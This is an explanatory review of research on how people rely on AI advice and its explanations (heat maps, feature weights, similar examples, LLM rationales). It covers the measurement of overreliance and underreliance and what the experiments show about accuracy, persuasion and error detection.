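# How people rely on imperfect AI explanations, and what it costs in speed and accuracy

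## What AI explanations are, how they go wrong, and how reliance is measured

Many AI systems that give advice also explain it. Diagnostic software may colour the part of an X-ray that most influenced its verdict, and a chatbot may write out an argument before its answer. Developers offer these explanations largely to help the person making the final decision judge whether to follow the system or overrule it. But the explanations can be wrong too, and a plausible explanation can lead someone to accept a bad answer.

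University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports a trial in which clinicians read case descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, together with an AI model's rating of whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the regions of the chest X-ray behind the rating. When the model was reasonably accurate, the rating alone raised the clinicians' own accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the rating with a heat map raised it by 4.4. The heat maps may have helped clinicians tell good ratings from bad ones, or they may only have made clinicians more willing to follow a model that was usually right. Either effect could raise accuracy, so these figures don't show which one occurred.

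In that trial, the rating is the *advice*, meaning the answer or recommendation the system gives. The heat map is the *explanation*, meaning anything a system shows to justify or account for its advice.

### Kinds of explanation

Feature weights are numbers that show how much each input influenced the output. *Artificial intelligence for detecting acute heart failure on chest CT* displays them for one patient as arrows. Red arrows point right for features that raised the predicted likelihood of heart failure, and blue arrows point left for features that lowered it. Longer arrows mean larger contributions. A heat map shows much the same thing for an image, as do highlighted words for a text. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, doctors found a heat map useful for locating a single abnormality on a chest X-ray.

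Other explanations consist of examples or text. A system can show similar cases, such as photographs of already diagnosed moles that resemble the patient's. It can also give a written rationale, which is a short argument in ordinary language. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) produces before its answer. Users may see the full trace or a summary.

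### Three faults

An explanation has false content when it contains an untrue statement about the case or an untrue inference. For example, a rationale might include a fever the patient never had.

Missing content is harder to spot, because every statement in the explanation may be accurate. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 people to decide on loan applications with the help of an AI recommendation. One group also saw how much each of six features, such as income and credit score, counted in the model. The researchers calculated these weights for the model as a whole, so they could be accurate without explaining why a particular applicant got a particular recommendation.

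The remaining fault is unfaithfulness. An explanation is unfaithful if it does not reflect what led the model to its advice, even if its statements are true. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), for example, participants judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive with the help of a model's prediction. To produce written rationales for one condition, the experimenters gave ChatGPT a review with a label and asked it to explain the label in under 50 words. ChatGPT had taken no part in the prediction, so its rationales could not show how the predicting model had worked.

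An explanation can also be faithful when the model's reasoning is wrong. Suppose a heat map accurately shows that a pneumonia model responded to a metal marker in the corner of the film. The inference behind the model's rating is worthless, and a clinician who sees the map has an excellent reason to ignore the rating. Medical knowledge is enough to catch false content and sometimes enough to notice what is missing, but it gives little help with unfaithfulness, which someone has to test for on the model itself. People also don't reliably react when an explanation's content is empty. Jakubik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations raised agreement with the AI even when their content was random.

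An AI can give correct advice with a wrong explanation, or wrong advice with a correct explanation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) credit Morrison and colleagues with accounting for these mismatches when measuring reliance. The table gives invented examples in which the software always advises "pneumonia".

| | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
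|---|---|---|
| **Right advice** (the patient has pneumonia) | The rationale cites a fever and a dense patch in the right lung. Both are there. | The rationale cites a dense patch in the left lung. The left lung is clear; the infection is in the right. |
| **Wrong advice** (the patient has heart failure) | The rationale cites a hazy patch and adds that such patches often mean pneumonia. Both statements are true, but it omits the enlarged heart and swollen legs. | The rationale cites a fever and a dense patch. The patient has neither. |

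Careful reading helps when correct reasons accompany right advice or false reasons accompany wrong advice. When the reasons and the advice don't match, it can mislead. A clinician who looks at the left lung, finds it clear and rejects the advice has acted reasonably but got the diagnosis wrong. In the hazy patch example, a clinician can check every statement and find no error, even though the advice is wrong. People may also not check at all, since checking takes time and effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) puts that time and effort at the centre of its account of reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that agreement with an AI's conclusion can also reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. A clinician who already suspects pneumonia may never notice that the software pointed at the wrong lung.

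### Trust, reliance and calibration

This vocabulary predates current AI and comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. In 2004 Lee and See reviewed that research in *Trust in automation* and defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. *Reliance* is behaviour, which in the case of AI advice means following it.

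Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and other factors can intervene along the way. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) describe the reverse case of a client who does not trust the bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

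People can rely on automation too much or too little, which Lee and See call misuse and disuse. They illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene after the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their examples of disuse include paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. For AI advice, the usual terms are *overreliance*, accepting wrong advice, and *underreliance*, rejecting correct advice.

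*Calibration* is the match between how much people trust or follow a system and how often it is right, either overall or case by case. Lee and See used "calibration" only for the general match between trust and capability, and used "resolution" and "specificity" for how finely trust tracks differences between levels of capability, between functions and between moments. If a clinician correctly believes that the software is right four times in five, her trust is well calibrated overall, but she may still not know which fifth of the ratings to doubt.

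### Measuring reliance from two answers

The obvious way to measure reliance is to count how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that this mixes influence with coincidence. A doctor who would have diagnosed pneumonia anyway has not relied on software that happens to agree. They therefore have each participant answer alone, see the advice, and answer again. They set aside cases in which the first answer and the advice match, since nobody can observe there whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Two ratios remain:

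- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who scores 1 on both uses the advice perfectly whenever it differs from their own view. About 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collect a first answer in this way. The hospital study *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* does too. Six intensive-care physicians looked for a collapsed lung on each X-ray unaided and recorded their assessment, and only then saw the heat map and gave a final diagnosis.

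An experiment that measures reliance in two steps, asking people for an answer before and after they see the AI's advice, may find less overreliance than the same software would produce in daily use. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before the AI's advice arrives, and that people may anchor on their first guess. Asking for an answer first is also a known form of cognitive forcing, an interface design that makes people think before they can accept advice.

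### Team accuracy

Two rates are enough to work out how often a person with an AI adviser will be right. One is agreement with right advice. The other is *error recovery*, the share of wrong advice that the person rejects and replaces with the right answer. If the AI is right with probability p, then

team accuracy = p × (agreement with right advice) + (1 − p) × (error recovery).

Schoeffer and colleagues write the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overrides, and they use it to show that the same overall rate of following advice can produce very different accuracy. In their example, an AI is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person accepts its advice in 7 cases out of 10. Accuracy is 100% if the person accepts exactly the seven correct pieces of advice, and 40% if all three rejections fall on correct advice. A person who cannot tell correct from incorrect advice and accepts 70% of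 each can expect 58% accuracy.

In an invented case, people make 100 yes-or-no decisions with AI advice. Without explanations, they accept 80% of the right advice and reject 50% of the wrong advice. Adding a persuasive explanation raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to 30%. If the AI is right in 90 of the 100 decisions, the number of correct decisions rises from 72 + 5 = 77 to 81 + 3 = 84. If it is right in only 50, the number falls from 40 + 25 = 65 to 45 + 15 = 60. The same explanation helps the same people in one setting and harms them in the other because the ten-point gain applies to right advice and the twenty-point loss to wrong advice. The two effects cancel when the AI is right two-thirds of the time (p = 2/3), since right advice is then twice as common as wrong advice.

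The rise to 84 also falls short of the 90 that people would have reached by accepting all of the AI's advice. *Complementary performance* means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Schemmer and colleagues set this as the standard for appropriate reliance, while Schoeffer and colleagues ask only that the team beat the AI. Even to beat the AI, people must correct more errors than the number of correct answers they discard. In the example, they correct three errors and discard nine correct answers.

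### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Something did change when the explanation arrived, but people hardly changed in their ability to tell right advice from wrong. They accepted more of both. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, gives each of these quantities its own number. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it by treating the acceptance of right advice as a hit and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. Then

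d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1). The first number, d′, measures *discrimination*. It is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The second, c, measures general readiness to accept, and it is negative for people who lean toward accepting. The table adds a second invented explanation, an informative one, to the example. With yes-or-no questions, the false alarm rate is 100% minus error recovery.

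| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with right advice | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Error recovery | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.84 | 0.76 | 1.81 |
| Readiness (c; lower means readier to accept) | −0.42 | −0.90 | −0.38 |
| Correct out of 100 when the AI is right in 90 | 77 | 84 | 88 |
| Correct out of 100 when the AI is right in 50 | 65 | 60 | 80 |

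The persuasive explanation slightly lowers discrimination but still adds seven correct decisions when the AI is accurate. An experimenter who tested it only with an accurate AI and reported only accuracy would call it a success. The informative explanation helps at both levels of AI accuracy.

Berger and colleagues show that taking more advice improves accuracy when the AI is better than the person and can reduce it when the person is better. How readily people should accept advice also depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict, so a reader checking drug doses should accept advice less readily than one checking restaurant tips. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates the payoff people lose by following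 the AI too often or too seldom from the payoff they lose by failing to distinguish cases where they should follow it from cases where they shouldn't.

Berger and colleagues examined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from skin cancer to deepfakes. When the AI's advice contradicted their own view, people adopted it in only 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6, which means that people discriminated poorly between right and wrong advice and were reluctant to change their minds, although the AI was right 77% of the time.

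Explanations sometimes shift people's readiness to follow the AI, much as in the invented case. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based ones and lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The confidence intervals are very wide (0.3 to 32.9% for the rise, 1.0 to 24.6% for the fall), so the direction is better established than the size. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect on how often they followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The researchers warn against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell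 right advice from wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues found a more favourable result. They asked 200 people to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, with or without highlighting of the words that had influenced the AI, and chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was right exactly half the time. Highlighting raised RAIR from 29.59% to 38.87%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), while RSR fell from 71.87% to 69.45%, which could easily be chance. They conclude that highlighting did not merely make people more compliant. Converting the group averages into d′ partly supports this conclusion, since discrimination rises from about 0.04 to about 0.23. However, it started near zero, and the participants with highlighting did not do significantly better than they had done alone.

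### Why questionnaires are a poor substitute

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system, which is easier than recording what they do with its advice. The hotel-review experiment measured both. Participants rated statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale, and average trust was about the same without highlighting (4.45) as with it (4.40). But highlighting led to a nine-percentage-point rise in how often people took correct advice they had first disagreed with, which a study using only the questionnaire would have missed.

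*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared self-reported reliance with behaviour. People who reported more reliance on the AI followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The correlation was weaker for the use of explanations (r = 0.26). Participants who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the system.

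Even a trust questionnaire that predicted exactly how often each person follows advice would not show whether they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis observe that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends that evaluators look at objective performance and error recovery as well as ratings of confidence and trust.

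Attitudes still matter because people tend to use what they trust, so asking doctors about a new program can help a hospital predict whether they will use it at all. But questionnaires can be misleading about who will catch the program's mistakes. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a scale of complacency toward automation. In one condition, people who scored as more complacent detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored as less complacent.

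## The view that explanations help people notice the AI's mistakes

People who build explanation methods expect explanations to help people correct the AI's mistakes. For example, a quality inspector might see a photograph of a circuit board with a score of 40 out of 100, which signals a likely defect. The score doesn't show where the problem is, so the inspector has to search the whole board or take the score on faith. If a heat map highlights a speck of dust, the inspector, who knows that dust is harmless, can approve the board.

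This argument assumes that the explanation for a wrong answer usually shows visible signs of the error, and that people know things the model has not learned. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, argue that experts cannot check a prediction against their own knowledge without an explanation. They predicted that experts with heat maps would follow right advice more often and also overrule wrong advice more often. The second prediction matters more here, because an explanation that was merely persuasive would also make experts follow right advice more often.

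Papers disagree about whether explanations help people notice the AI's mistakes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats explanations as one of the two main ways to reduce overreliance, the other being designs that make people consider the evidence for themselves. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls the idea that explanations calibrate trust one of the field's false assumptions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of medical studies, found both good and bad effects.

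### How people come to overrule the AI

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they used AI advice. Half of them used census data to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The others read online biographies and chose the person's profession from five options. Everyone answered 16 cases alone and then saw the same cases again with the AI's prediction and an explanation. The AI was wrong in six of the 16 cases.

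For eight of the cases, the explanation showed feature weights as bars or highlighted words. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar cases from the model's training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

Sometimes participants overruled the AI because they already had a strong sense of the outcome. One ignored a prediction about a truck driver because they knew that hauling private goods pays well. Sometimes they disagreed with the features the AI used. One noticed that it had used "university" in a biography but not "adjunct", and took this as a sign that "professor" was wrong. Sometimes the explanation showed that the AI was unreliable on this sort of case, most clearly when it had got both similar cases wrong.

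The table combines the researchers' counts for the two tasks. The figures in brackets show how the same people did on the same cases before they saw any advice.

| Share of correct answers | With feature weights | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 88% (alone: 73%) | 88% (alone: 68%) |
| When the AI was wrong | 21% (alone: 40%) | 44% (alone: 49%) |
| All cases | 62.5% (alone: 61%) | 71% (alone: 61%) |

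When the AI was right, people reached the same accuracy with either kind of explanation. The difference came entirely from cases where the AI was wrong, in which feature weights cut people's accuracy roughly in half and examples lowered it only slightly. So people were no better at avoiding the AI's errors with examples than on their own. But examples let them gain from right advice while keeping most of what they already knew, and that was enough for complementary performance because the AI alone scored 62.5%.

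Most of the advantage came from cases where the AI had been wrong about both similar examples. This happened in 23 of the 78 decisions with wrong advice and in none of the 130 with right advice. Participants answered correctly in 20 of those 23 decisions, but in only 14 of the other 55 with wrong advice. Feature weights that pulled about equally in both directions were a weaker warning sign. Few participants noticed this pattern, and it also appeared when the AI was right.

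Chen and colleagues give other reasons. Highlighting appears on the text itself, and one participant described scanning the coloured words instead of reading on. With examples, people could read the case first and look at the examples afterwards. People also learned from the examples. One participant switched from "psychologist" to "teacher" after a similar biography showed that an organisation mentioned in both was connected with teaching. Feature weights led some people to reject correct advice because of a detail, such as a weight for occupation that seemed too low.

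The recordings also show that people can notice a bad explanation and follow the advice anyway, which the developers' argument doesn't account for. In ten decisions in the biography task, participants with highlighting switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. In four of these, they had disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless.

Chen and colleagues call their figures exploratory. The sample was small, 42% of participants considered themselves experts in machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made them more attentive than usual. Nobody saw advice without an explanation, so the study can't show whether similar examples are better than a bare prediction. The examples also came with true answers, which makes them partly a record of how the AI performs on similar cases. That record seems to matter, since an earlier experiment by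 Wang and Yin found no advantage for examples but, as Chen and colleagues note, used only ones the model had classified correctly.

### Heat maps for factory workers and radiologists

Senoner and colleagues compared explained and unexplained AI advice by testing professionals on the kind of work they did for a living. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers with an average of nearly 14 years' experience each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw a quality score from the AI, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of suspected defects. In a second experiment, run online, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained one. Again, everyone saw a score and only some saw a heat map.

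The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on faultless items and accuracy on defective ones, so people could not score well by approving everything. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among radiologists (1.1 to 8.3).

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
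|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory results support both predictions. Workers with heat maps followed more of the correct advice and overruled more of the wrong advice, and on average did slightly better than the AI alone (95.6%). Radiologists with heat maps also followed more of the correct advice, but they overruled less of the wrong advice. They found no more lesions than their colleagues, and their gain came from raising fewer false alarms.

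Calculated from these averages, d′, the measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, rises from about 2.6 to 4.1 for the workers but only from about 0.8 to 0.9 for the radiologists. The radiologists also became clearly more willing to accept advice. This difference between the groups may be because a missing component is obvious once someone looks at the right spot, whereas a faint shadow on a lung stays ambiguous.

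Despite the thousands of recorded decisions, the evidence on error detection is limited. Judging from its accuracy figures, the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. With heat maps, the average worker therefore overruled wrong advice on about half a board more, and mistakenly rejected right advice on about ten fewer boards. The radiologists' decline in overruling wrong advice was about a third of one X-ray per person. Both percentages depend heavily on which five errors the AI happened to make.

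Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online who had no training in inspection. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as they had raised the experienced workers'. This complicates the claim about human knowledge, because novices should have gained much less if heat maps worked mainly by letting experts apply what they know. The maps may simply have shown everyone where to look.

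### Studies in which the AI was always right

Two medical experiments that seem to support the developers' view never showed participants a wrong answer.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, recruited 223 physicians in the United States and Canada. Of these, 106 were radiologists and 117 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often read X-rays but have little formal training in doing so. Each physician reviewed eight chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, and half of the X-rays also had arrows pointing to the relevant area. Some physicians believed the advice came from an AI, and others believed it came from a radiologist.

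The arrows improved the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.66% (p = 0.042). The radiologists improved by 3.41%, which could be chance (p = 0.120). The non-radiologists reached 86.8% when the advice had arrows and was labelled as coming from an AI, close to the 88.0% that radiologists reached when it had no arrows and was labelled as human. That could matter in a hospital with no radiologist on duty at night.

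However, the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with the advice, so a physician who accepted every suggestion without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. The result shows that arrows made physicians more likely to agree with correct advice, but not whether they would have caught an error. Gaube and colleagues wanted to test an ideal case, and they expect that their participants would have followed wrong advice too, since physicians often did so in an earlier experiment with the same materials. The arrows also lacked the faults of model-generated explanations, because a senior radiologist drew them by hand.

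The other experiment, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* by Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), tested 121 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. The clinicians first used the Centor Score, a standard symptom checklist, to diagnose four patients. They then diagnosed four others using a mock-up of an AI that analyses throat photographs. The AI's prediction came with either figures on its general accuracy, feature weights for signs such as pus and redness, or similar throat images with their diagnoses.

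| | Centor Score | AI with accuracy figures | AI with feature weights | AI with similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strep cases recognised | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Other sore throats correctly identified as not strep | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |

The jump from 10% to about 60% can't be credited to explanations, because accuracy figures, which don't show why the AI reached a particular diagnosis, worked as well as the other two additions. The comparison with the checklist was also uneven. The AI gave a plain "positive" or "negative", while the Centor Score gave even the real strep cases a likelihood of only 11 to 17%, so a clinician who took the score at face value would have answered "negative".

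Similar examples did help clinicians recognise patients without strep, significantly more than the Centor Score or feature weights did, but not significantly more than accuracy figures. This fits the pattern in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but here too the AI made no mistakes for clinicians to notice. Clinicians also did not always act on the AI's advice when they agreed with it. For patients without strep, they asked for a confirmatory test in 30% of cases with the Centor Score, 40% with similar examples and 51% with feature weights.

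Chen and colleagues and Senoner and colleagues escape this objection because their participants did see wrong advice.

### When the reader and the AI are both wrong

Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, also included wrong advice. They asked 4,302 people recruited online to judge whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. One group worked alone, another saw only the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction plus the words it was based on. For the sentence "The external canal is clear, and the tympanic membrane is normal", for example, the explanation cited "normal" and "clear". The researchers used two models, one right about 89% of the time and the other about 70%.

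Each person judged only one sentence, so the researchers used the majority vote on each sentence. On sentences that the unaided group got wrong and the AI got right, explanations raised the share of correct final answers from 76.4% to 88.9%, which could be due to persuasion. But explanations also raised the share from 25% to 50% on sentences that both the unaided group and the AI got wrong, where a purely persuasive explanation would have lowered it.

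The likely cause is what psychologists call the weak evidence effect, in which people support a claim less when they are given a poor argument for it than when they are given none. When the AI wrongly called a sentence abnormal, the explanation sometimes cited words such as "left" or "canal", which only name a place in the body. Readers didn't need medical training to see that these were bad reasons. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites related research in which explanations helped people monitor their own judgement when the explanations made it easy to see how human and model reasoning differed.

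Guessing between the two possible answers would be right 50% of the time. The explanations seem to have reduced the influence of the wrong advice without helping readers much to find the right answer. The result also rests on a small part of the data. Only 184 of the 1,048 majority votes in the main analysis concerned sentences that the unaided group had got wrong, and the AI was right about many of those. Genc and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations for sentences that the unaided group had judged correctly.

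## The view that explanations persuade people whether or not they are right

A system can give reasons for any answer, including an absurd one. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* notes that in 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results, advised people to eat rocks and described the health benefits. Most readers know enough to reject that advice. According to this view, when readers can't easily judge an answer, they take the fact that the system gave reasons, and that the reasons are long and well written, as a sign of competence and don't weigh what the reasons say. An explanation would then make them more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong.

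*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* is a position paper by nearly 50 researchers, who criticise explanations added after the fact to models too complex to read directly. They list five assumptions behind such explanations that they consider false:

- people need to know how a model works before they can trust it;
- AI reasons much as people do;
- people and AI both form knowledge largely by computing over data;
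- an AI system can produce reliable knowledge without continuing scrutiny from human experts;
- explanations bring users' trust into line with how far the system deserves it.

Only the last directly concerns persuasion. Against it, the paper cites an experiment whose researchers concluded that people take explanations as "a general signal of competence". When the AI in that experiment was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The paper also cites a study in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. It proposes that experts test and certify a system's output, much as doctors have relied on clinical trials of paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how the drug works.

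Trust ratings are weak evidence about reliance, though, so the case depends more on experiments that record what people decide.

### An AI no better than the people it advises

In several experiments published by 2020, people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually far more accurate than the people. In one of them, people sorting genuine from fake reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that makes people follow such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing from the explanation.

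Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as the people it assisted. In two of their tasks, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or mostly negative. In pilot tests, people working alone had scored 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews, and the researchers picked 50 of each on which the AI scored 84%. The third task used 20 logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. People had scored 67% on these and the AI scored 65%.

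About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Some worked alone, and some saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence as a percentage. The rest also saw an explanation, which argued for the recommended answer, for the two likeliest answers, or for the recommended answer with the second added only when the AI was unsure. For reviews, the explanation consisted of highlighted words or sentences. For exam questions, one of the researchers condensed the book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong ones, so even wrong recommendations came with a well-made argument. Participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

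On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure, which was more than the AI scored alone. When they also saw reasons for the recommended answer, they scored 88%, and the one-point difference could easily be chance. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on book reviews or exam questions either.

On beer reviews and exam questions, people who saw reasons for the recommended answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so their average performance stayed about the same. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

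Book reviews were an exception, where explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people working alone usually judged correctly, and the researchers suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and became warier. One participant wrote that they had stopped taking the advice after two wrong answers. Participants could learn this way because the experiment told them after every review whether they had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, includes only ten studies that gave such feedback during the main task. The exception may also be due to which mistakes the AI happened to make, since it was wrong on only eight reviews in each set and seven exam questions.

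Participants' own accounts suggest that few used explanations to check the AI. In written descriptions of how they had used its help, 138 people mentioned using the explanations. Of these, 17 mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning and 29 to read faster. On beer reviews, people also liked better explanations more, but were not significantly more accurate with them. The explanations were useful to 53% of people when a researcher had chosen the highlighted text and to 38% when software had.

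### Length and rhetoric

Language models can write explanations much longer than a few highlighted words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's explanations and asked them to estimate the probability that each of the model's answers was right. Some questions were trivia, and others were multiple-choice exam questions on specialist subjects such as physics.

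The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants averaged about 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed little of it to participants.

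A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a statement of the model's confidence (about nine words). People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the confidence statement, and the data favoured no difference over a difference by about four to one.

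Most participants knew too little about the subjects to check the explanations. When they answered the exam questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The researchers also varied whether an explanation sounded sure or unsure regardless of the model's actual confidence, which probably pushed participants' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones towards chance at every explanation length. So the experiment measured the effect of length on readers who can't judge the argument. A reader who knows the subject, such as a physics teacher, might well use a longer explanation to find the mistake in it.

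If people respond to rhetoric, more persuasive wording should also make them agree more often. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o predict whether people earned more than a certain amount and whether students would pass a class. It was right about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. The model explained its predictions in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The 320 participants each judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right. A quarter of the participants saw predictions without explanations.

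The type of explanation affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03) but had no measurable effect on accuracy (p = 0.44). Contrary to what the researchers expected, the neutral style produced the only clearly significant rise in agreement compared with showing the prediction alone. The effect was weaker for the extremely persuasive style, perhaps because people found its exaggerated language unconvincing. Having an explanation at all seems to have mattered more than how persuasive it was. In an unplanned analysis, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones.

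### Averages across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A g of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations did not significantly change either difference.

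| Average difference (g) | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Compared with the better of person and AI | −0.21 | −0.25 |

An earlier meta-analysis of 44 studies from nine papers, summarised in *Explain To Decide* (2023), also found no significant difference between advice with an explanation and advice alone.

These averages fit the persuasion view, since agreeing more with both right and wrong advice can have effects on accuracy that cancel out. But the averages would look the same if people ignored explanations. The table also mostly compares separate experiments, which differed in many ways besides the explanations.

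In the 2024 analysis, it did matter whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the help of an AI that scored 73%. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with an AI that also scored 73%, so they would have done better by copying it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

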